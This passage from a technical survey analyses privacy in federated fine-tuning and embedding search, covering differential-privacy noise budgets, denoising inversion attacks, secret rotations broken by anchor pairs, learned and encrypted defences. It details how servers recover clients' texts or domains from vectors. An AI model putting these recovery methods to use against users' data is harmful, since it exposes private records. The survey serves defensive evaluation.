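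There is little evidence on fine-tuning large models, though. The tests on models with 30 and 65 billion parameters covered inference, which involves no gradients. The attacks on fine-tuned clients used models with at most eight billion parameters, and the controlled experiment that measured what gradients add used a 124-million-parameter model and very short texts. None of these studies measured how much text a server would recover while a client fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on long documents.

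### What a leakage test should report

A server that can recover 94 per cent of a client's tokens needs no separate attack to identify the texts as medical. If a defence makes the words unreadable, the server needs the domain test again. It could average each text's activations into one vector and run the similarity test on that vector.

To measure text recovery, a tester can reuse the public texts with fictitious details from the centroid test and run them through the planned split, with the planned defence switched on. The simple lookup is a quick first check, but a low score needs confirmation from a stronger attack such as SipIt or ActInv. For training traffic, the tester should also run an attack that uses gradients. The report should give three scores for each attack:

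1. Token recovery is the share of tokens that the attack places correctly. The tester should compare it with the score of a guesser that never sees the traffic, since anyone can guess some common words.
2. Whole-document recovery is the share of texts with every token correct. The report must state the length of the texts and whether a missing space counts as an error.
3. Recovery of names and numbers is the share that the attack reproduces in full. A tester cannot infer this from the other scores. On medical data, PIDI scored 0.90 in BLEU for Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.77 on a measure of how well it recovered names and similar details, whereas Słowikowski and Majewski found names easier to recover than common words. Names, numbers and record identifiers need separate rates, each based on enough examples. Politis and Pappas had 716 names and 297 numbers, but only two identifiers, too few to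 show whether a defence protects them.

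## Choosing a defence that adds noise

A client can add random noise to its vectors before uploading them. The right amount depends on what the client wants to hide, because noise that hides a single text may still reveal the client's domain. The client can use differential privacy to calculate the amount for each purpose.

### Differential privacy at two levels

Suppose a clinic's upload would look almost the same whether or not it had included one patient's letter. The server could then learn almost nothing about whether the letter was there. Differential privacy turns this idea into a condition on a randomised method $M$. For every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

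$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how many times more likely an output can be with one dataset than with the other. The limit is about 2.5 times at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and about 72 billion times at $\varepsilon = 25$, which rules out very little. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for this limit to fail.

The Gaussian mechanism meets this condition by adding normally distributed noise to every coordinate. The standard deviation $\sigma$ depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, which is the greatest distance the exact result can move between two neighbouring datasets:

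$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This formula holds for $\varepsilon$ below 1. The guarantee covers anything the server does with the noisy result, including trying to remove the noise.

What the noise protects depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Under record-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in one text, while under client-level privacy they can be any two datasets the client might hold. A domain is a property of the whole dataset, so replacing one of 100 medical instructions with a financial one doesn't change the client's domain. A record-level guarantee can therefore hold even if the server correctly identifies every client's domain.

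Clients must add the noise themselves if it is to protect them from a curious server. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-FedAvg, an early client-level method in which the server adds the noise. This protects clients from each other but not from the server.

### How much noise FedDCA would need

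Assume that a FedDCA client scales its embeddings to length 1, that every cluster holds ten texts, and that replacing a text leaves the clustering unchanged. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so one replaced text moves its centroid by at most 2/10 = 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.00001$,

$$\sigma = \frac{0.2 \sqrt{2 \ln 125{,}000}}{0.9} \approx 1.08$$

Over 1,024 coordinates, this noise has a length of about 34, while the centroid's length is at most 1. The noisy centroid therefore points in an almost random direction, so searching with it would return almost random public records.

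Noise hides a client's domain less well than it hides the exact vectors. The server can use public texts to work out the direction from financial to medical embeddings, then measure only how far each centroid lies along it. The noise along that direction is 1.08, compared with 34 across the whole vector, and averaging the client's ten centroids reduces it to $1.08/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.34$.

Client-level privacy has to allow for all ten centroids changing at once, each by up to 2, so the whole upload can move by $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$ and the noise rises in proportion. The last row of the table applies if medical and financial clients lie 0.6 apart along the domain direction and the server draws its dividing line halfway between them, where guessing would be right half the time.

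| | Record-level | Client-level |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the upload | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Noise per coordinate | 1.08 | 34 |
| Length of the noise on one centroid | 34 | 1,090 |
| Noise along the domain direction, ten centroids averaged | 0.34 | 10.8 |
| Server's accuracy at telling medicine from finance | 81% | 51% |

Record-level noise protects individual texts well. A server trying to decide which of two candidate texts was in the data would be right at most 54 per cent of the time. But at FedDCA's default settings it would be a poor choice for a client, because it ruins retrieval and still lets the server identify the domain in four cases out of five. Client-level noise hides the domain but damages retrieval even more.

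Record-level privacy requires much less noise when clusters are larger. With 1,000 texts behind each centroid, the noise falls to about 0.011 per coordinate, or a length of 0.34, and retrieval could probably still work. A minimum cluster size therefore reduces the noise a client needs, and it also makes inversion harder. However, noise this weak does not hide the domain. The noise required for client-level privacy also does not fall as a client gains texts, because the client's whole dataset could still be different. The same applies to the noisy client profiles that Shams Saryazd and Gandomi tested.

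#### Why k-means weakens the calculation

The figure of 0.2 holds only if the clustering stays fixed, which k-means does not guarantee. If the new text falls in a different cluster from the old one, one cluster loses a text and another gains one. If each had ten texts before, the two changes together can move the upload by 0.27. K-means may then reassign other texts and shift more centroids. A text alone in its cluster has a sensitivity of 2, which requires ten times the noise.

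Setting the noise by the actual cluster sizes creates a further problem, because those sizes depend on the private data. The client could instead assume the worst case for k-means, but the noise would then be close to the client-level amount.

One option is to stop clustering on private data. The server could publish ten reference vectors, and each client could assign every text to the nearest one, add up the embeddings in each group, and divide each sum by a fixed 10. Replacing one text would then change the upload by at most 0.2, whatever the group sizes. Dividing by 10 instead of the group's size changes only a centroid's length, which FedDCA's selection ignores. The groups might fit the client's texts less well than its own clusters would, and nobody appears to have tested how much this would reduce coverage.

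### Repeated uploads

Each new upload gives the server more information about the same data. If a client sends the same centroid four times with fresh noise, the server can halve the noise by averaging the four copies. By the simplest rule, $T$ uploads that each satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ together satisfy $(T\varepsilon, T\delta)$. A tighter analysis shows that a client can keep the overall guarantee fixed by increasing the noise on each upload in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so each of 20 uploads needs about 4.5 times as much noise as a single upload would.

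A FedDCA client avoids this problem because it uploads its centroids only once. A client in another protocol can avoid it by storing the noisy vectors and resending them each time, as long as its data and encoder do not change.

LoRA updates are computed from the same private texts and count towards the same privacy budget. In *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), each client clips its LoRA matrices to a maximum norm and adds Gaussian noise to every entry. The main experiments used $\varepsilon = 25$, well outside the range where the standard formula for setting the noise holds. With two of 20 clients active in each of 200 rounds, a client takes part about 20 times, and adding up $\varepsilon$ over those rounds gives 500 for each matrix. Xu and colleagues do not report a total.

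Their calculation also sets the sensitivity equal to the maximum length, although two matrices of that length can be twice as far apart. Even this weak protection lowered accuracy with ordinary federated averaging, from 44.6 to 42.5 per cent on a test of general knowledge and from 38.1 to 22.7 per cent on one of counterfactual reasoning. Noise on updates may also fail to hide topics, as Ma and colleagues found for small classifiers.

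### The noise option in FedHDS

In the version of FedHDS with noise, Qin and colleagues squeeze each coordinate of the two-dimensional centroids into the range from −1 to 1 and then add Gaussian noise. They take the sensitivity to be 2, the width of that range, which gives

$$\sigma \ge \frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Using the whole range is sensible here because t-SNE arranges all of a client's records together. Replacing one record can move every point on the map, so dividing the range by the cluster size would not be safe. But a centroid has two coordinates and can move by $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$, so the bound should be somewhat higher, and higher still for a client that sends several centroids.

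In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the noisy version beat random selection of training records when the noise variance was at most 0.1. With more noise, it scored about the same as random selection.

Noise at the levels where the method still had an advantage may well confuse a casual observer, but it is too weak for the theorem's differential privacy guarantee to apply. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to be below 1, and even at those limits the formula gives a minimum variance of about 1.8. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the minimum is about 116, more than a thousand times the variance of 0.1 at which the method still had an advantage.

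A client that needs strong privacy could instead pick its training records at random and upload no centroids. Without noise, the version of FedHDS in this test beat random selection by only 0.7 to 1.3 points in ROUGE-L on the same dataset and model, so the client would lose about one point.

### Noisy class averages

Some federated methods have clients upload prototypes, which are averages of the embeddings in each labelled class. A prototype resembles a FedDCA centroid, except that labels define the groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier defences often added noise to prototypes without first limiting the length of each embedding, and so had no formal privacy guarantee. Clipping every embedding to a maximum length $R$ gives a class average over $n$ examples a sensitivity of $2R/n$.

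The VPDR method spreads the noise unevenly across coordinates while keeping the same record-level guarantee. The client scores each coordinate by how well it separates the classes and picks the best fifth, using a tenth of the privacy budget to keep the choice private. Those coordinates get about 39 per cent less noise than they would under an even spread, and the rest get about 72 per cent more.

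In a text experiment on AG News with 20 clients and $\varepsilon = 1$, VPDR reached 37.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 34.3 per cent for evenly spread noise, when clients had very different mixtures of topics. When the mixtures were similar, both methods reached about 90 per cent.

VPDR's choice of coordinates is unhelpful for hiding a domain. VPDR adds the least noise to the coordinates that separate classes best, and a server would probably use those same coordinates to recognise a topic.

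The privacy tests, which used images, show the gap between the two levels of privacy. One attack tried to tell whether an image was in the training data, where guessing would score 0.5. Another searched for an image whose features matched the noisy prototype, then checked whether that image belonged to the right class. Without noise, the image was always in the right class. The table gives the results for evenly spread noise at $\varepsilon = 1$, and those for VPDR were almost the same.

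| Images | Membership score, no noise | Membership score, with noise | Right class, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects | 0.67 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Objects in four visual styles | 0.56 | 0.50 | 54% |
| Digits | 0.61 | 0.55 | 83% |

For the objects in four styles, the noise made the membership attack about as accurate as guessing, but the other attack still identified the right class more than half the time. With ten digits, a random guess at the class would be right 10 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues regard the near-chance membership scores as strong protection. That is a fair conclusion for single images, but it does not extend to what a client's images have in common.

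### Noise on token vectors: PrivTune

In split fine-tuning, the client sends a vector for every token, so it cannot rely on averaging to lower the sensitivity. Later methods follow two earlier ones. DP-Forward (2023) adds noise to the matrix of a text's token vectors during the forward pass to meet a strict form of differential privacy. In Split-and-Denoise (2024), which was designed for running a finished model, the client adds noise to its token vectors and then denoises the server's output with a small model that takes the added noise as an input.

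Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PrivTune*, try to lose less accuracy by choosing the direction of the noise. The client runs the first three layers by default and keeps the labels, and the server trains the LoRA weights. For each token, the client takes these steps:

1. It finds a shift that makes the token's vector less like its nearest neighbours and more like tokens three steps away in a network of neighbours. The shift also moves the vector away from the centre of its class.
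2. It limits the shift so that the vector keeps most of its meaning and stays within the usual range of embeddings.
3. It draws random noise centred on this shift. A fixed shift alone would be predictable, and an attacker could learn to reverse it.
4. It scales the noise by the token's importance, so that words that matter for the task change less.

For classification, a word is important if it is much more common in one class than in the others. For text generation, a token is important if attention from other tokens is concentrated on it. In a medical dataset, drug names and diagnoses could therefore receive less noise than ordinary words. However, the published formula gives important tokens more noise, so anyone implementing PrivTune should check whether the scaling increases or decreases the noise for these tokens.

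#### What the guarantee covers

PrivTune uses a relaxed form of differential privacy called $d_\chi$-privacy. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ at distance $d_\chi(x, x')$ and any output $y$, it requires

$$\ln \frac{\Pr[M(x) = y]}{\Pr[M(x') = y]} \le \varepsilon \, d_\chi(x, x')$$

The server should find it hard to distinguish similar inputs, but the protection weakens as the inputs get further apart. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the probabilities of the same output for two inputs a distance of 1 apart can differ by a factor of about 22,000. An $\varepsilon$ on this scale is therefore not comparable with the 0.9 in the FedDCA calculation.

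PrivTune does not keep this guarantee after shifting and rescaling the noise, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. If two tokens receive different amounts of noise, a vector very far from both is much more likely to come from the token with more noise. The ratio of the two likelihoods grows without limit as the distance increases, so no fixed bound holds. The evidence for PrivTune is therefore its performance against attacks.

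#### Results against standard attacks

The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Attack success means success at recovering the input text.

| $\varepsilon$ | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.6% | 96.3% |
| 80 | 51.4% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 41.2% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 21.0% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 89.8% |

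On a question-answering dataset, PrivTune scored about 60 on ROUGE-L with an attack success rate of 10 per cent, while the methods with strict differential privacy scored close to zero.

In a separate test on blog posts, random noise without the optimised shift reduced attack success from 79.8 to 11.8 per cent and accuracy from 98.3 to 88.1 per cent. With the full method, attack success was 8.8 per cent and accuracy was 92.4 per cent. So the noise alone provided most of the protection, and the other steps mainly recovered accuracy.

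In these tests, the attacker knows the client's layers but not how the client makes the noise. Now that the method is public, a server could run PrivTune on public texts and train an attack on the resulting vectors. To infer a client's domain, it could average the client's noisy vectors and compare the result with averages from public texts treated the same way. Averaging over 20,000 tokens shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 140, and PrivTune would shift the reference texts in a similar way. Liu and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, so the figure of 8.3 per cent is best read as a result against attackers who have not adapted to the defence.

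### How an attacker can learn to remove noise

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every embedding coordinate was for some time a popular defence against Vec2Text, because it badly disrupted the attack but barely affected search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) showed that much of this protection disappears when the attacker expects the noise.

Vec2Text compares the embedding of its guess with the target embedding. If the encoder adds fresh noise to every output, both embeddings are noisy. In 768 dimensions, the noise in each has a length of about 0.28, and the noise in their difference has a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks until mostly noise remains, and the corrections stop helping.

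The new attack, DAEI, first trains a denoiser, a small neural network that estimates the exact vector from the noisy one. Normally this would require examples of exact vectors to learn from, which the attacker does not have. DAEI gets around this with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which measures a denoiser's expected error from noisy vectors alone, provided that the noise is Gaussian and its strength is known. For a noisy vector $y$ with $d$ coordinates and a denoiser $h$, the estimate is

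$$\|h(y) - y\|^2 + 2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial h_i(y)}{\partial y_i} - d\sigma^2$$

The squared distance penalises the denoiser for changing the vector too much, and the sum for copying small fluctuations in its input. A denoiser that returned $y$ unchanged would score $d\sigma^2$, the expected error of the noisy vector.

A case with one number per text shows why this works. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the noisy values have an average square of 4, and the denoiser can only multiply each value by a constant $a$. The average of the estimate is then $4(1-a)^2 + 2a - 1$, which is smallest at $a = 0.75$. The attacker can therefore find the best constant without seeing any exact values. DAEI applies the same method but replaces the constant with a neural network, which can learn the more complicated shape of real embeddings.

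The attacker then trains Vec2Text on the denoised vectors and their texts, fine-tunes the denoiser and the text model together, and denoises both the target and every guess before comparing them. The attacker must query the encoder to build the training set, but needs only one noisy vector of the private text. Embedding the same text several times lets the attacker estimate the noise strength.

The table gives BLEU scores for reconstructions of up to 32 tokens. The middle column is for a version of Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors without a denoiser.

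| Texts | Vec2Text, no noise | Vec2Text, noise | DAEI, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions and passages, GTR-base encoder | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Web questions and passages, GTE-base encoder | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Medical exam questions, absent from training | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

On the GTR-base texts, token F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.77. With the noise doubled to 0.02, DAEI still reached a BLEU score of 0.40, although it had been trained only on the weaker noise. Wang and colleagues did not report how many names or numbers the attack recovered, and they attacked single embeddings rather than centroids. A default FedDCA server would have an easier task than their attacker in one respect, because it has the encoder and can generate any number of pairs of exact and noisy vectors.

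### Guaranteed noise and tuned noise

The DAEI experiments used noise with no stated $\varepsilon$, at a strength based on earlier tests of what stopped Vec2Text. For a single embedding of length 1, a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ would need noise of about 10.8 per coordinate, over a thousand times the DAEI level. For an average over 1,000 texts, noise of about 0.01 is enough for the same guarantee at record level. The protection therefore depends on both the strength of the noise and how much changing one text can change the protected vector.

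Tuned noise has been shown to work only against attacks that someone has tried, and a better attack can overturn that evidence. This applies to PrivTune, secret mixup, and FedHDS at the noise levels that worked. Tuned noise can still be worth using. In the medicine and finance example, noise of about 7.5 per coordinate, less than a quarter of the client-level amount, would hold the server to 55 per cent accuracy. But this depends on the assumed gap of 0.6, and a client whose data stood out more would be easier to identify.

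An organisation considering tuned noise should test it against an attacker that trains on noisy vectors, uses a denoiser, and averages across centroids and rounds. For noise with a differential privacy guarantee, it should ask for the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, whether neighbouring datasets differ in one text or in all of a client's texts, and how the sensitivity bound accounts for clustering. It should also ask for the total privacy loss over every upload, including the LoRA updates. A client that wants to hide its domain needs a client-level guarantee, but at FedDCA's scale the noise this requires makes the uploads useless for the server's search.

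## Choosing a defence that hides the vectors

Noise strong enough to hide a client's domain also ruins a FedDCA server's search. Other defences try to keep the vectors useful while making them unreadable. Clients can apply a secret rotation to their vectors, train a network to remove information about the words, or encrypt the vectors so that the server can compute on them without decrypting them.

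### A shared secret rotation

A rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$, so it leaves every dot product unchanged:

$$(Ru) \cdot (Rv) = u^\top R^\top R\, v = u \cdot v$$

Rotating the vectors with a secret matrix $R$ preserves their lengths and therefore every cosine similarity between them. If all FedDCA clients multiply their centroids by the same $R$ before uploading them, the server can still calculate coverage and will select the same centroids as it would without the rotation. This adds little overhead. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the matrix takes up about 4 MB, and rotating ten centroids takes about 10 million multiplications.

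After the rotation, the server can still group similar clients and label a group from one known member, as with the secret matrix that Zhang and colleagues tested on images. But the rotation stops the server from comparing centroids with its own reference texts or running a standard inversion attack, because both require vectors in the encoder's original coordinates.

A secret rotation does not protect the vectors under FedDCA's default design, in which the server searches the public instructions. The server would need the rotated vectors of those instructions, and it can embed the same public text with the ordinary encoder, so each instruction would give it an anchor pair. A federation that relies on a secret rotation therefore has to let the clients do the searching.

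### How anchor pairs reveal the rotation

The toy encoder from earlier gives (3, 4) for a question about insulin, (4, 3) for one about blood sugar and (4, −3) for a request for a sorting program. Suppose the clients turn all vectors by a secret angle $\theta$, and the server learns that the uploaded vector (−1.4, 4.8) belongs to the insulin question. Both vectors have length 5, so

$$\cos\theta = \frac{3 \times (-1.4) + 4 \times 4.8}{25} = 0.6, \qquad \sin\theta = \frac{3 \times 4.8 - 4 \times (-1.4)}{25} = 0.8$$

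The angle is about 53 degrees. The server can now turn every other vector back by the same amount. An unknown upload of (0, 5) becomes (4, 3), the vector for the blood sugar question.

A secret transformation could also be a reflection, which a second pair would distinguish from a rotation. The rotation puts the sorting request at (4.8, 1.4), while the reflection that fits the first pair would put it at (−4.8, −1.4).

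In more dimensions, this is the orthogonal Procrustes problem from the discussion of anchor pairs. With the same matrices $U$ (unknown space) and $V$ (attacker's space), the attacker uses singular value decomposition to factorise $U^\top V$ into $A \Sigma B^\top$. The matrix $AB^\top$ then turns the uploads back.

*SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) measured how many pairs this takes. It shortened embeddings to 192 numbers, applied one secret rotation to all of them, and tested whether an attacker could match 400 rotated vectors to the right documents among 10,000.

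| Anchor pairs | Cosine between recovered and true vectors | Right document ranked first | Right document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Recovering the full rotation took about one pair per dimension, but the attacker could identify documents with far fewer. A rough reconstruction is enough if it lies closer to the right document than to the other 9,999. This attack works only if the right document is among the candidates. The attacker can infer the domain without the candidates or the rotation, by using the anchor texts' rotated vectors as references.

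### Using more than one rotation

Kurilenko's proposed defence, SHARD, makes each anchor pair less useful. It leaves a short prefix of each vector visible for a coarse search. The prefix covers the directions in which the embeddings vary most. SHARD then divides the records into cells by prefix and rotates the rest of each vector with a secret key for its cell.

With one cell, an attacker needed 32 pairs to match at least 90 per cent of the hidden parts to the right records. With 256 cells, the attacker needed 8,192 pairs when they were scattered at random. That is about 34 pairs per cell, so the extra cells add little protection against an attacker who can obtain pairs from the target's own cell. Kurilenko concludes that there is no safe threshold and claims neither differential privacy nor a cryptographic guarantee for the stored documents.

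The visible prefix matters more for domain inference. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a prefix with a quarter of the coordinates was enough to recover 55 per cent of each document's ten nearest neighbours. The neighbours of a medical text are mostly medical, so a server could probably group documents by subject from the prefix alone.

In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) studied a related idea for company databases. Each access policy has its own secret transformation, so a user's query finds only documents that the user may read. This separation worked as intended in the three published methods they tested. But an attacker with 200 to 400 pairs could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80 per cent of the original top-ten search results. The attacker needed hardly more pairs for encoders with 1,024 numbers per text than for those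 with 384, which fits the finding that most of the variation lies in relatively few directions. They assume that the attacker gets these pairs by colluding with the database provider, and note that a provider alone would normally have none.

Even without any pairs, the provider could still tell which documents shared a policy. K-means grouped the protected vectors by policy almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.97 to 1.00, compared with about 0 for unprotected vectors. An encoder's embeddings share an average vector, and each key moves it to a different place. If every client in a federation used its own rotation, the server might be able to group the centroids by client even after they had been shuffled to hide who sent them.

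A dishonest client could leak a shared rotation and expose every client. Separate rotations protect against this collusion because each client can reveal only its own. However, FedDCA's server could then no longer compare centroids from different clients, because they would lie in unrelated coordinates.

Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*, examine a way to restore the comparison. The clients agree on a list of artificial reference vectors and keep it from the server. Each client rotates the list with its own key and uploads the result, and the server aligns the rotated lists. But a colluding client can give the server the original list, and the server then has anchor pairs for every client. Nosaka and colleagues prove that the server can then recover each rotation exactly if the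 list spans every dimension, which takes at least 1,025 vectors for an encoder like FedDCA's.

Their solution adds noise to the rotated reference vectors but not to the private ones, so the colluding server can only estimate each rotation. On two collections of face images, this kept more accuracy than adding noise to the private vectors, at settings where the attacker could rarely link an image to a person. Nobody appears to have tested it on text. It is also a weak defence against domain inference, because a server that can align the clients well enough to compare them can also group them.

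### Rotated activations in split models

Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, apply secret rotations to language models that a client and server run together. In their system, ConjFormer, the client looks up a vector for each token, multiplies it by a secret rotation $U$ and sends it to the server, which runs all the transformer layers. The client has already adjusted the server's weights to match. Where a layer would compute $Wx$, the server holds $WU^\top$ instead, and

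$$(WU^\top)(Ux) = Wx$$

Additional secret matrices disguise the results inside each layer. The only change needed to the model's design is that its normalisation steps must scale all coordinates by the same factor. After fine-tuning on medical abstracts, perplexity was between 1 per cent lower and 0.4 per cent higher than for ordinary models.

Without the rotation, an attacker who compared each vector with the public list of token vectors could identify the right token within ten guesses 17 to 39 per cent of the time. The rotation prevents this comparison. The attacker can still try to recover $U$ by aligning the server's disguised weights with the public originals, but the best such attack identified the right token within ten guesses at most 1.3 per cent of the time.

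Yukhimchuk and colleagues are open about what the server can still see:

- Vector lengths do not change. If the client used the public token vectors unmodified, their lengths alone would identify nearly every token. The client must therefore fine-tune these vectors and keep the new ones private.
- Distances between vectors and repeated tokens stay visible.
- Attention scores, which measure how strongly tokens influence each other, also stay the same. The server can collect them as a fingerprint of each token until the client fine-tunes the model again.

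They also warn that known texts or a reused key may allow stronger attacks, but they did not test these attacks. In models such as Llama, a token's starting vector is the same wherever the token appears, so the rotation acts like a cipher that replaces each word with a fixed symbol. A server that knew the text of one document could recognise the same words in every other document sent under that key, without recovering the rotation.

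ConjFormer is also hard to use for split fine-tuning. It requires the client to fine-tune the entire model, which split fine-tuning is meant to avoid, and then upload the disguised weights. A version for training would need new tests, since the server would also receive gradients.

### Approximate embeddings in the server's space

*Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025) presents STEER, a method for searching a database whose encoder belongs to the provider. The user embeds a query locally with a different encoder, translates the vector into the provider's space, and sends only the translated vector. To learn the translation, the user embeds harmless public texts locally and requests the provider's vectors for the same texts. FedDCA* uses a similar translation, but the server learns and applies it.

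With the best translations, the share of relevant documents found in the first 100 results fell by less than 5 percentage points on four collections and by 5 to 7 points on the fifth, Natural Questions. The drop was larger for the first five results, which on Natural Questions contained 51 to 54 per cent of the relevant documents instead of 63 per cent.

The translation is inexact, which disrupts inversion. Vec2Text's ROUGE-L score fell from 77 on the provider's own embeddings to between 22 and 24 on the most accurate translations. But the attack model was trained on exact embeddings. A provider could embed public texts with several likely encoders, translate the embeddings, and train a new attack model on them, much as DAEI's attack model was trained to handle noise.

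He and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If the user chooses from $|M|$ encoders and $|N|$ translation methods, the provider's chance of guessing the right combination is

$$P = \frac{1}{|M| \cdot |N|}$$

They treat both numbers as practically infinite and the chance as negligible. But the user has already translated the query into the provider's space, so the provider can run the similarity test immediately without guessing the translation. The search works only because the translated vector lies near documents on the same subject, and that closeness also reveals the query's subject.

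STEER makes a query's exact wording harder to recover but offers little protection for its topic. In one of the paper's examples of a failed inversion, the query asked where the body best absorbs iron, using the chemical symbol "fe". The reconstruction was garbled but still described the absorption of iron. Another query asked whether Kermit the Frog was part of *Sesame Street*, and the reconstruction contained both "Sesame" and "Street".

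### Training a network to remove the words

A learned defence can be more selective than a rotation. Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, pass each embedding through a 24-layer network that turns it into a protected vector $\hat{e}$. They train the network to minimise

$$L = \ell_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, I(z, \hat{e}) + \beta\, I(k, a)$$

The first term penalises poor performance on the intended task, such as finding similar questions. The second estimates the mutual information between the protected vector and the text, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Because text consists of separate symbols, the estimate uses a numerical summary $z$ of the text, produced by another network. The third term pushes keywords $k$ away from their antonyms $a$, so that "hot" and "cold" remain distinguishable. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms.

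On a question retrieval task with T5 embeddings, Eguard cut an attacker's token F1 for word recovery from 98.2 to 3.6 per cent, while retrieval accuracy fell only from 96.9 to 96.7 per cent. Two noise-based defences cut accuracy on the same task to about 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues report that, across the models and tasks, Eguard protects more than 95 per cent of tokens and keeps over 98 per cent of task performance. Each training batch took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long with Eguard as without it.

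They did not test whether an attacker could infer the topic, but their results suggest that some attributes remain easy to read. On film reviews, a classifier using the protected vectors recognised whether a review was positive with 93.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.3 per cent without protection. The network was trained to support this task, but a server with labelled reviews could train the same classifier. If the task is to find records on the same subject, the protected vectors must keep information about the subject.

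Identifying a text's domain requires little information. A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most about 300 bits, while naming one of four equally common domains takes two bits. A defence could therefore remove 99 per cent of the information about the text and still leave enough to identify the domain.

The clients could have the network remove the domain too. In FedDCA, this would conflict with the search, which has to favour medical records for medical clients when the public dataset covers many subjects. Hiding a finer attribute, such as a hospital's name, might be easier because the search does not depend on it.

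An organisation can test whether Eguard prevents domain inference by passing public reference texts through the same encoder and network, then running the similarity test on the protected vectors. A server can run the same test if it has the network or gets it from a colluding client.

### Calculating with encrypted vectors

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Suppose a client wants the dot product of its private vector (3, 4) with the server's vector (4, 3), and its secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a number, the client adds a random multiple of the key:

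$$3 + 17 \times 1{,}009 = 17{,}156, \qquad 4 + 52 \times 1{,}009 = 52{,}472$$

The server multiplies these by its own numbers and adds the results:

$$4 \times 17{,}156 + 3 \times 52{,}472 = 226{,}040$$

The client divides this by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 24, which is the correct dot product. This toy scheme is easy to break. Real schemes also add small random errors. The widely used CKKS scheme packs a whole vector into one encrypted message and returns approximate results.

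Wang and colleagues suggest homomorphic encryption for FedDCA's retrieval. How much it would hide depends on who does each step:

1. The client encrypts a centroid and keeps the key.
2. The server computes an encrypted score for every public instruction, without learning the centroid or the scores.
3. The client decrypts the scores, so only the client learns the ranking.
4. The client requests the 1,000 best records.

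The last step reveals the domain, because the server sees which records the client requests. Private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a record without revealing which one, could prevent this. Downloading the whole dataset could too, but a client that does that can search it locally without any encryption.

In Kurilenko's SHARD, the client narrows the search to a short list, which the server then scores under encryption. Scoring 128 candidates took 2.4 to 3 seconds and returned 30 MB of encrypted scores. The errors were tiny, and the top result never changed in 315 trials. At the same rate, scoring FedDCA's 387,296 public instructions would return about 91 GB for each centroid, compared with 1.6 GB to download all the vectors. Packing many scores into each message could reduce this greatly, but Kurilenko did not build that version.

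Encryption makes more sense for selecting centroids, because they are private and a client cannot download everyone else's. To compare encrypted centroids from different clients, the server needs them under a common key. If every client holds that key, any one of them can collude with the server and let it decrypt everything. Splitting the key so that decryption needs several clients would prevent this. Someone must still decrypt the similarities or the final selection, and anyone who sees all the similarities can group the clients.

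*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) encrypts both the stored documents and the queries, so the cloud server can read neither. The server finds similar documents by following links between neighbouring documents in an encrypted index. Comparing similarity scores is difficult because the encryption scheme, CKKS, can only add and multiply efficiently. In one mode, the server approximates the comparisons with polynomials, while in the other the client does some of them.

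| Mode | Recall | Time per search of 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Server works alone | 72.45% | Under 1.29 seconds |
| Client helps | 74.45% | About 7.91 seconds |

Missing about a quarter of the best matches may be acceptable when a client needs 1,000 useful training examples, because slightly less similar records could work just as well. Li and colleagues also include measures to stop the server from reconstructing the index by tracking which parts it accesses. However, their design assumes a trusted client, so a federation would have to decide who holds the key before relying on PRAG to protect against collusion.

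### Searching inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot inspect while it runs. The data are readable inside it, so the program can use ordinary arithmetic. Before sending anything, a client performs remote attestation, which means checking a signed report from the hardware that identifies the program inside.

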